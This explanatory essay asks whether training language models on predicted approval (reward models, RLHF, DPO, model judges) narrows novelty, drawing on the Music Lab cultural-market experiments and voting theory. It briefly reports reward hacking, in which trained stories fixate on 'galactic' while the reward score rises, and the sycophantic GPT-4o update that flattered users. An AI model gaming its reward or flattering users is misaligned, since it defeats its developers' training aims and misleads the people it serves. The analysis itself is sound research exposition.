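# Does Optimizing for Predicted Human Approval Suppress Novelty in Model Outputs?

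## How models are trained on predicted approval, and what novelty means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Companies train these models further to make chat assistants, and much of that training rewards answers that a second program predicts people will approve of. Critics suspect that this pushes models to repeat the same familiar jokes, story structures and business ideas. Whether they are right depends on how the training works and on what "new" means.

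### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, mostly from the web. A base model doesn't reliably answer prompts. Given "Tell me a joke about coffee", the running example in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), it may well continue with a request for a joke about tea, or with the rest of an imagined forum page. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completed a sentence about who was US president in 2006, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia.

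Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that set the pattern. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and built an SFT dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Since then, developers have come to use other models to write many of the example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes example answers "written by humans or existing models". For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, developers used about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two other models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

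After SFT, the model answers the coffee prompt with a joke, but nothing in this stage marks one joke as better than another. To get those comparisons, developers ask labelers to rank several answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time (nine answers yield 36 pairs) across 33,000 prompts. Two labelers agreed on which answer in a pair was better about 73% of the time.

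### Turning choices into a score

People are too slow to grade every answer that the next stage of training generates, so developers train a stand-in, the reward model. It is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Developers fit that number to the labelers' choices with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

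$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1.5 to joke A, the old one about the coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged, and 0.5 to joke B, which describes cold brew as coffee on a gap year. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 labelers in 100 will pick A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the gap. The training loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice. If a labeler picked A, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap slightly, whereas if the labeler picked B, the loss is 1.31 and a larger update narrows the gap.

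If 60 of 100 labelers choose the mugging joke, the best-fitting gap between the two jokes' scores is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41. The 40 who preferred the cold brew line affect only the size of that gap. Their joke still gets the lower score, so a procedure that picks the highest-scoring joke will choose the mugging joke for everyone.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict labelers' choices. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models matched the choices of labelers they had trained on 72% of the time and those of labelers in the held-out group 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which labelers agreed with one another.

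### Training against the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No one needs to read the answers at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

Developers restrain the search for the highest score with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The penalty compares the trained model with a reference model, normally the SFT model from which this stage starts. For each answer, it subtracts from the reward the logarithm of how many times more probable that answer has become, multiplied by a strength called beta. Suppose the reference model produces the mugging joke once in 100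 tries and the trained model produces it every second time. The joke has become 50 times more probable, the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9, and with beta at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.39 points of reward each time the trained model produces the joke.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate, and to keep its answers varied instead of collapsing to a single high-reward answer. The designers of this training therefore saw loss of variety as a risk, but whether the penalty is strong enough to prevent it is a separate question.

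Training can push a model outside the region where the reward scores are accurate, and its outputs can then get worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short stories against a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. Over 200 training steps, the reward score kept rising while the score on a separate creative writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, though no labeler had asked for it.

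Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best compromise between reward and penalty has an exact formula, so a developer can calculate an answer's implied score from the model itself. This score is beta times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model. With these scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, developers can train the model directly on the labelers' pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred joke and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The model doesn't generate jokes for scoring during this training, but it is still fitted to predicted approval. Preference optimization is the umbrella term for RLHF, DPO and related methods.

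### Whose approval, and rewards that are not approval

"Human feedback" is now a loose term for this training, because many pipelines have replaced the human labeler with a model judge, a language model that rates or compares answers. Olmo 3 is a clear example because its data are public. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO stage used 125,000 pairs built on the rule of thumb that a stronger model's answer is better than a weaker model's, and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model. No person chose between the two answers in either set. Findings about human labelers' preferences therefore don't automatically apply to such a model, and researchers have to check the judge's preferences as well.

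Other developers have the judge score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of several large Chinese models, and GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play data explicitly include creativity. Scoring a rubric item such as "names three artifacts" is nearly a factual check, while scoring one such as "uses engaging language" still depends on the judge's taste. Baldo and colleagues argue that preference reward models remain useful for open-ended tasks because a rubric covers only what its writers thought of.

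Models can also be trained on approval from real users. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days after launch. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal.

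A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests, rather than from predicted approval. An unconventional program earns the same reward as a conventional one if both pass. Verifiable rewards can still narrow a model's outputs by favouring whichever method succeeds most reliably, but that narrowing doesn't result from a human preference for the familiar.

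Verifiable rewards are now standard for mathematics and code, and they are usually applied after preference optimization. The open recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) starts its verifiable-reward stage from a DPO model. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the same order because, on a 7-billion-parameter model, verifiable-reward training gave better overall results after DPO than after SFT alone. Since a current assistant has typically had both kinds of training, it is hard to attribute any change in its jokes to one of them.

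There is no objective way to check whether the coffee joke is good. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this point in 2024, when he called the reward model "just a vibe check" and asked how anyone would give an objective reward for telling a joke (quoted in Willison, 2024). Reinforcement learning has changed a lot since then, but for humour, fiction and brainstorming, developers still rely on approval from people or models. People also want something new most often in these tasks.

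### Diversity, novelty and creativity

Complaints about sameness conflate properties that can vary independently. Diversity is a property of a set of answers: how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Novelty is how much a single answer differs from what already exists, regardless of the model's other answers. Creativity is usually defined as novelty combined with value. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates quality, novelty and diversity for this reason. In its tests of 17 models, the novelty measures often correlated weakly or even negatively with the others.

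Outputs can be diverse without being novel. A model asked for ten coffee jokes might give ten different ones, all copied from joke books. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) gives an example from chemistry, in which a model that reproduces known molecules can score 0.8 out of 1 for diversity and zero for novelty. In the opposite case, a model's molecules are all new to science but nearly identical, so it scores 1 for novelty and 0.1 for diversity.

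Novelty without value is even easier to produce, for example by shuffling the words of a joke. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, shuffled the words of short stories and tested whether model judges preferred the originals to the scrambled versions. Every judge passed when asked which text was "better", but every post-trained judge failed when asked which was "more creative", and one picked the scrambled version 87% of the time. A model judge's creativity score may therefore reflect mere strangeness.

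Automatic measures have a similar weakness. A common one measures novelty by counting word sequences that don't appear in a large reference collection of text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared that count with 8,618 annotations by expert writers. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter on this measure did not strike the experts as creative.

Novelty also needs a reference point. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in human history. *Creative Priming* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and uses the easier standard, counting an answer as new if it differs from the model's own earlier answers. It does so because historical novelty is nearly impossible to confirm outside a few areas, such as open problems in mathematics. This standard is sensible for an experiment, but it brings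 novelty close to diversity, and a model could do well on it by giving answers that are already familiar to people, such as old jokes, as long as it hasn't given them before.

Test names add to the confusion between novelty and diversity. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) classifies NoveltyBench, a widely used benchmark, as a measure of diversity. One of the benchmark's prompts asks for the roll of an imaginary 20-sided die. No answer can be novel, but a model that always gives the same number lacks diversity. A low score is evidence of mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on one or a few of the many acceptable answers, but it doesn't show that the outputs have become more familiar. The "galactic" stories illustrate the difference, because a fixation on that word makes the stories more alike but isn't typical of how people write.

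### The question in testable parts

"Does optimizing for predicted approval suppress novelty?" is too big to test in one go. It breaks into parts that can each come out differently:

1. Does the approval signal favour the familiar? Between two equally good jokes, do labelers, or the model judges that replace them, tend to pick the more typical one? Researchers call such a tendency typicality bias.
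2. Does the training objective amplify this? A 60–40 split among labelers could yield a model that tells the favoured joke 60% of the time, or one that tells nothing else.
3. Do outputs in fact narrow? That takes comparisons between base models and their post-trained versions on the same prompts, with diversity and novelty measured separately, and with some control for quality, because a base model's variety includes a lot of rubbish.
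4. Is approval the cause? SFT sits between the base model and preference optimization, and verifiable rewards often come after it, so a before-and-after difference can't settle this. Open models help here. Olmo 3's developers released the model at each stage, along with variants that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The companies behind the leading models have not published their full recipes, as Lambert notes, so answers about those models rest on inference from open ones.
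5. Does it matter? Someone who wants one decent coffee joke loses nothing if the next person gets the same one. A novelist looking for an unfamiliar plot might lose a good deal, and so might a readership whose writers all consult the same assistant.

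## Why hits in cultural markets resist prediction

Record labels, film studios and publishers were trying to predict what people would approve of long before reward models existed, and they often fail. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records invested $2.2 million in the singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in its first three months. Salganik and Watts (2009) recount both cases in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* and cite an estimate that major labels lose money on 90% of the artists they sign.

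Hits outsell the average product by orders of magnitude, yet experts struggle to recognise them in advance. Experts may misjudge people's tastes, but tastes may also be only part of what makes a hit. If buyers follow one another, a small early lead can grow into a large one, even if it came about by luck. Sales records can't separate these explanations because they show only what happened, and not, for example, how Harry Potter would have sold after a slower first month.

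### The Music Lab experiment

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running the same market several times. They built a website, Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands, and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site popular with American teenagers. To keep the songs unfamiliar, they excluded any band that had played in more than ten states or given more than 15 concerts in the past month. Two music experts checked the final list and recognised none of the names.

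Participants saw a menu of bands and song titles. They could click on a song to hear it, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it for free if they wanted. The site randomly assigned each participant to an independent condition or to one of eight "worlds". People in the independent condition saw only the names. People in a world also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and each world developed separately. About 700 people entered each world, and about 1,400 entered the independent condition.

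The researchers ran this design twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person, with the download counts beside them. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column sorted by downloads, so popularity was much harder to ignore. Participants had about a 20% chance of listening to the currently most popular song in the first experiment and almost a 50% chance in the second.

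A song's success was its market share $m_i$, meaning its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} |m_i - m_j|}{2S\sum_{k=1}^{S} m_k}$$

Here $S$ is the number of songs. $G$ is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 as one song's share approaches 100%.

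To measure unpredictability, they compared each song's share across worlds. If a song got 5% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference for that pair of worlds was 0.03. They averaged these differences over all 28 pairs of worlds, and then over all songs:

$$U = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

The independent condition had only one world, so the researchers randomly split its participants in half, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

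Salganik and Watts give the Gini values for both experiments. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzes the same data and gives the unpredictability values.

| | Experiment 1: random grid | Experiment 2: sorted column |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality (Gini), worlds with download counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Inequality (Gini), independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
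| Unpredictability, worlds with download counts | 0.008 | 0.0127 |
| Unpredictability, independent condition | 0.005 | 0.004 |

With 48 songs, the average share is about 0.021. In the second experiment, a song's share typically differed between two worlds by more than half that amount, even though the songs were identical and the people came from the same pool. The effects were smaller in the first experiment, and in a 2008 talk, *The puzzling nature of success in cultural markets*, the researchers called them statistically significant "but of modest magnitude". Unpredictability rose from the first experiment to the second, but the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p of about 0.06).

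The independent condition still has some unpredictability because any two groups of 700 people will differ a little by chance. Those differences shrink as the groups grow. Krumme and colleagues built a simulation that reproduced the second experiment's results and ran it for 100,000 listens, about 40 times as long as the real experiment. Unpredictability fell to 0.00005 without download counts but was still 0.0083 with them. A larger audience averages out random differences between people but doesn't undo an early lead that later listeners have followed.

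### How much quality mattered

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition. On average, better songs were also more popular in the social-influence worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' market shares were the hardest to predict, so failures were easier to pick out than hits.

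Salganik and Watts then asked how much an executive would gain from perfect market research. Their measure of error adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares over all 48 songs, so it is 0 for a perfect forecast and can't exceed 2. In the second experiment, an executive who guessed that every song would get an equal share would have an error of 0.77. One who knew every song's share in the independent condition and used those shares as the forecast would have an error of 0.65, which is only 16% lower.

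Predicting the exact share of every song is harder than the task most executives face, as Salganik and Watts acknowledge. Tastes were also far from random. When the researchers averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the first and second experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Someone could have found out which songs tended to do well, but not which song would win in a particular world.

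### False popularity and a different audience

If popularity makes a song more popular, false popularity might too. Salganik and Watts tested this with 12,207 participants in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). After a period in which downloads built up normally, one world continued with the real counts. In two others, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking by swapping the counts of the most and least popular songs, then the second and second-last, and so on. New participants in those two worlds saw the false counts as if they were real.

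For most songs, the false ranking was self-fulfilling, and songs that only seemed popular became popular. But the best songs recovered over time, so the market didn't settle into the inverted order. Participants who saw the inverted rankings also downloaded fewer songs overall. The researchers call their results partial and speculative, but the recovery suggests that false popularity has a limited effect.

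*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) offers a mechanism that could explain such recoveries. Many people may choose whatever is most popular, while a substantial minority chooses what is best. The minority's choices make the better option more popular, which gives later arrivals a reason to choose it, and it can eventually take the lead. For a good song to recover this way, it needs enough independent-minded listeners and enough time.

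In the 2009 paper, Salganik and Watts also repeated the second experiment with 2,930 new participants, divided between two worlds and an independent condition. The new participants were older and more international than the original group, and 38% were women, compared with 74% before. They listened to an average of 7.7 songs each, up from 3.6. Inequality in the two worlds was about the same as before. Unpredictability was lower, though still clearly higher than in the independent condition. Salganik and Watts suspect that people who sample more songs are less likely to overlook the good ones. That would also fit the better forecasts in this group, where knowing the independent shares cut the error by 38%.

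The overall pattern held with the new audience, but different songs became hits. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight original worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. A song's success with one audience was practically useless for predicting its success with the other. When Salganik and Watts used shares from a world in one experiment to forecast a world in the other, the error was 2% lower in one direction and 3% higher in the other than if they had assumed that every song would get an equal share. Differences in taste contributed, since the two groups' independent choices were only weakly correlated (0.37).

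### What download counts change

Krumme and colleagues separated listeners' choice of which song to try from their decision to download it after hearing it. In their analysis, the counts affected only which songs listeners tried, a more limited effect than the word "herding" suggests.

Their analysis also found that how often people clicked on a song was almost unrelated to how often they downloaded it once they had heard it. Popularity in the independent condition, the original measure of quality, therefore reflects attractive titles as well as good music, so a good song with a dull title would look like a weak one.

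The distinction helps explain why one laboratory study found no effect of social influence on market shares. Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018), in *Songs of a Future Past*, gave 1,107 participants, nearly all of them university students, a choice of just ten songs from the US charts of 1968. Participants had a budget for two songs at 0.99 euros each. Some saw star ratings, some saw download counts, and some got a recommendation after their first purchase. None of these cues changed the songs' market shares, though people who saw them listened to more music. But when the researchers put the songs in a scrolling list with only three visible at a time, shares became less equal.

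In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) explain the null result by noting that participants spent almost 17 minutes on average exploring ten songs, so they had little need of other people's choices to decide what to try. They point out that most real markets have far too many products for anyone to try them all. The laboratory study also had no separate worlds in which counts could build up. Its cues came from the control group's choices and stayed fixed, so it couldn't show whether a lucky early lead would grow.

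Van Hentenryck and his collaborators raise a different objection: unpredictability comes from how a market uses popularity, and popularity needn't have that effect. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, start from the model that Krumme and colleagues had fitted to the Music Lab data. The probability that the next person tries product $i$ is

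$$P(\text{try } i) = \frac{v_i\,(A_i + d_i)}{\sum_j v_j\,(A_j + d_j)}$$

where $v_i$ is the visibility of the product's place on the page, $A_i$ is its initial appeal and $d_i$ is the number of purchases so far. Having tried it, the person buys it with probability $q_i$, which is the model's measure of quality.

Sorting songs by popularity amplifies early luck, because a higher download count and a more visible position both make the next person more likely to try a song. Suppose two songs each have an appeal of 10 and are equally visible, but one has five early downloads and the other has none. If the chance of trying a song is proportional to its visibility times the sum of its appeal and downloads, the next person tries the first song with a probability of 15/25, or 60%. If the site then moves that song to a place that is twice as visible, the probability rises to 30/40, or 75%.

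Van Hentenryck and colleagues change only the sorting, so purchase counts stay visible but the highest-quality product always gets the most visible place. They prove that this product then ends up with the entire market, with probability 1. Each purchase of a product makes another more likely, and the best product gains most from this because it is both the most visible and the most likely to be bought once tried. But if two products are equally good and equally visible, their final shares depend on chance.

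So popularity can make a market predictable, although here perfect predictability comes with a monopoly. The proof also assumes that someone knows the quality of every product. The researchers say a site can quickly estimate quality from the fraction of people who buy a product after trying it.

In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) asked 1,621 participants to choose one of ten science stories, read it, and recommend it if they liked it. They compared four ways of presenting the stories and tested each with four separate groups. When participants could see the stories' popularity, sorting by estimated quality gave significantly more predictable results than sorting by popularity. The researchers found no significant difference in predictability between sorting by quality with popularity shown and a random order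 with popularity hidden, but they note that their study was too small to detect a modest difference.

The test favours quality sorting because Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality from all 16 worlds combined. Every world sorted by quality therefore showed the same order at any given moment, while each world sorted by popularity had its own. The shared order would make the quality-sorted worlds more alike even if the estimates were poor. People running a real market also have no parallel worlds to draw data from, though they can collect more data before setting a ranking.

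Forecasts also improve once a product is on sale. Colbaugh and Glass (2009), in *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes*, treat online markets as systems whose early behaviour can be used to predict their outcomes, even if the products' features can't. Epstein and colleagues cite later work by Shulman and others, which found that a product's early adopters are highly effective predictors of its eventual popularity. This is compatible with Music Lab, because if early leads tend to grow, knowing which products have them helps predict which will succeed. These methods can't help an editor assess an unpublished manuscript, which has no early adopters yet.

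### Films, songs and posts outside the laboratory

Real markets add advertising, critics and a constant flow of new products. In *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, De Vany and Walls (1999) analysed the revenues of more than 2,000 films. The biggest hits earned so much that the distribution that best fit the revenues had infinite variance. The average therefore never stabilises, because another giant hit can always shift it. A studio can calculate a film's expected revenue, but not a useful margin of error. This result is consistent with audiences following one another, but doesn't by itself show that they do.

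A song's content does give some indication of whether it will succeed. Interiano and colleagues studied more than 500,000 songs released in the UK between 1985 and 2015 in *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs in and out of the top charts* (2018). Songs that charted tended to sound happier and more suited to parties than the rest, and acoustic features like these helped a model predict which songs would chart. Its predictions improved when the researchers added whether the artist had recently had a hit. Predicting whether a song will chart is much easier than predicting how big a hit it will be.

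Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, examined how much forecasts of popularity could improve with better data. They predicted how widely posts would spread on Twitter, using detailed information about the content, the users and the users' past success, but their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated the spread of posts on a similar network, where they could control what the forecaster knew. Highly accurate prediction was possible in principle, but only if the posts were nearly equal in quality and the forecaster knew that quality almost perfectly. Small errors in judging quality substantially reduced the maximum possible accuracy.

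A much more optimistic result got wide press coverage in 2023. In *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak reported that they could identify hits with 97% accuracy from listeners' neural responses, which they inferred from heart-rate sensors. With data from 33 listeners and 24 songs, a simple statistical model reached 69%. They reached 97% by training a more complex model on a large synthetic dataset generated from the original measurements.

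The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that this test was contaminated. The synthetic records all derived from the same 24 songs, so the test data closely resembled the training data, and a model could score well by recognising songs it had effectively seen before. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do with a new song. The 69% doesn't have this problem, but it rests on only 24 songs, about half of which were hits, so random guessing would have got about half of them right.

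### Novelty and success

None of this work measured whether the winners were new or familiar. *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?* (Askin and Mauskapf, 2017) did, using nearly 27,000 songs from the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart. The researchers calculated how typical each song sounded by comparing its acoustic features with those of other songs on the chart. Songs that sounded too much like their recent competitors were less likely to reach the top. The most successful songs differed somewhat, but not radically, from the rest, and this held after the researchers accounted for the artist's earlier success, genre and record label.

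However, every song in the sample had already reached the chart. The finding is about which charting songs climb highest, and it can't show how unusual songs fare with the labels and radio stations that decide what gets heard. If labels and stations reject the strangest songs, the sample leaves out many failures and perhaps some songs that would have succeeded.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) looked for a similar pattern in 17.9 million scientific papers by examining the pairs of journals that each paper cited together. Pairs that appeared more often than chance would predict were classed as conventional, and those that appeared less often as unusual. Papers that combined very conventional references with a few unusual pairs were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited. Highly novel papers without the conventional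 base didn't have the same advantage.

A successful song in Askin and Mauskapf's data is slightly unusual overall, while a successful paper in Uzzi and colleagues' data is mostly very conventional with something unusual added. These are different patterns, so the two studies together don't show that moderate novelty works best. Both studies also measure success by popularity. Scientists find papers through other papers' citations, much as Music Lab's participants found songs through download counts, so a high count partly reflects an early lead.

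Unusually, Epstein and colleagues examined novelty and social influence in the same experiment. They repeated the Music Lab design with "ganimals", AI-generated images of hybrid animals, and 549 people voted for their favourites. As with the songs, visible votes made success more unequal and less predictable. Users of the site, including some of the voters, also recorded whether each animal had features such as eyes, a head or scales, so the researchers could see what kind of animal won. Where people voted independently, many worlds converged on the same familiar type, a dog-like animal with a head and eyes. Some of the worlds with visible votes favoured other types, and a few came to prefer underwater creatures with no eyes, nose or head. The popular animals within those worlds were also more varied.

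The experiment got far fewer voters than planned, and the differences between worlds were significant on one measure of distance but on two others only where the animals appeared in a list. Still, independent votes favoured familiar animals, and the influence of other voters led some groups away from them. This result goes against the common assumption that following the crowd always makes culture more uniform.

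## What the evidence on hits implies for a reward model

Only a narrower version of the argument from Music Lab to language models holds up. The full argument is that nobody can predict hits, so a reward model, which predicts approval, can't recognise a future hit and gives high scores to whatever resembles past favourites. Training would then remove the rest, including unusual work that might have become a hit. Each step of this argument has a gap.

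Hits are partly predictable. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) forecast the appeal of songs from the artist's past success and other facts known at release. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, they say that such information explained roughly a third of the variation in success. That is better than guessing, but far less than a record label would want.

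### Labelers judge alone

In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik and colleagues found that a song's success was harder to predict when listeners could see what others had downloaded. Labelers who compare a model's answers don't see one another's choices, so the average approval of a large pool of labelers should be easier to predict than a hit.

Approval can still be hard to predict when people judge alone, because their tastes differ. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories written by language models. Their agreement was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers' checks suggested that the readers disagreed because they valued different things, not because they were careless.

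A model judge showed none of this division. In 20 of the pairs, one story came from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and the other from the related model DeepSeek-V3. R1's stories got 43% of the readers' votes, but the judge preferred them in 95% of the pairs. The researchers had tuned this judge on an older set of stories with larger differences in quality, where its ratings correlated at 0.64 with people's average ratings. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human ratings per example, likewise found that model ratings matched human ones less well where the raters disagreed.

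*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, and kept a pair only if at least two of three expert annotators agreed on which text was better. Standard reward models picked that text 52.7% of the time. The best of three models that write out their reasoning first picked it 81.8% of the time in English and 73.3% in Chinese, although the other two scored between 50% and 63%. So the preferences were fairly predictable, but standard reward models didn't capture them.

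These results look more like indifference to novelty than a bias towards the familiar. The annotators' scale gave top marks for creativity and lower marks to competent but predictable writing, so a reward model that consistently preferred predictable writing should have scored well below 50%, but the scores were near 50%. Some of the figures may also be wrong, since two of the four standard models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

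### Average approval and the upper tail

Only the part of the argument about selection holds up. A reward model ranks answers by their predicted average approval, while hits are rare and far above average. A kind of story can have low average approval and still produce most of the hits.

Suppose, as an invented example, that every story has a true appeal score and that scores follow a bell curve within each kind of story. Familiar stories average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and unusual stories average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A story needs an 8 to be a hit. That threshold is four standard deviations above the average for familiar stories but only one and a half above the average for unusual ones.

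| | Familiar stories | Unusual stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance that one story is a hit | about 0.003% | 6.7% |
| Chance of at least one hit in twenty | about 0.06% | 75% |
| Chance that one story scores below 4 | about 0.003% | 31% |

The 75% chance of at least one hit in twenty stories is $1-(1-0.067)^{20}$, where 0.067 is the chance that a single story is a hit. Someone who wants a hit and can read twenty stories should ask for unusual ones, but ranking by average score always picks familiar ones.

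This follows only if the reward model can identify the kind of story but can't predict how good a particular one is. If it could predict that one unusual story deserved a 9, it would score that story above nearly all the familiar ones, and training would favour it. The unpredictability of quality therefore matters even when people don't copy each other.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why a reward model's mistakes about the best answers do so much harm. In their analysis, RLHF gives the highest-scoring answers disproportionate weight. They calculated that if a reward model ranked the best answers in reverse order, results would look acceptable at first but collapse as training moved the language model further from its starting point. If it ranked just the top 10% correctly and misgraded the rest, results would soon come close to the best possible. But language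 models rarely produce excellent answers before RLHF, so developers have few examples for teaching a reward model to recognize them.

The choice of score also matters. If developers gave one point to a hit and nothing to any other story, unusual stories would earn 0.067 points on average and familiar ones 0.00003, so the same training would favour unusual stories. Maximizing average approval can favour familiar stories, but averaging alone doesn't cause this.

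### What comparisons leave out

Labelers usually compare answers instead of scoring them, which changes the ranking again. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to comparisons from people with differing preferences ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. A narrow win counts as much as a huge one, so strong enthusiasm for an answer does little to raise its rank.

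In the invented example, a random unusual story beats a random familiar one about 31% of the time. Familiar stories also have the higher average rating there, but comparisons and averages can produce different rankings when readers disagree about a story. Suppose everyone gives a familiar story a 6, while 30% of readers give an unusual one a 10 and the rest give it a 5. The unusual story has the higher average, 6.5, but loses 70% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to those comparisons will score the familiar story higher.

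Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ranking by Borda count and ranking by average score must agree if people's scores scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. Familiar and unusual stories are unlikely to meet that condition. The researchers also simulated a case that violates it. Everyone agreed on the value of options averaging less than 0.8, but each option averaging 0.8 or more was worth double its average to half the people and nothing to the other half. The learned scores followed the Borda count rather than the averages. In this case, the Borda count ranks a divisive option with an average value of 0.9 level with an uncontroversial one worth only 0.4.

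*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count tends to favour consensus candidates and smooth over sharp disagreement. It also notes that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless answers and changes as developers collect data. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat the tendency towards consensus as always bad. Giving more weight to extreme preferences would help a minority that badly needs an answer, but it could also give influence to people with dangerous tastes.

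*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that a reward model's continuous scores rank one answer above another even when the two are equally good, and that language models can learn to exploit these meaningless differences. A slightly higher score for familiar stories could therefore influence training even if labelers thought unfamiliar ones were just as good.

### Does disagreement point to something valuable?

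This matters little if divisive work is simply worse. Startup investing offers some evidence, because investors make their money from a few very large successes. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) uses data from 67 competitions in which judges individually scored 2,650 startups. Among startups with the same average score, those that divided the judges more later raised more money, earned more revenue and had more successful exits, and they were no more likely to fail. Disagreement predicted success best for startups with distinctive descriptions.

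Some venture capital firms act on a similar idea. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, in *Catching outliers*, found that major firms let a single enthusiastic partner approve an early-stage investment but use majority votes for later-stage ones. In their model, letting one partner approve a project works better when a few projects are worth far more than the rest, and requiring more agreement works better otherwise.

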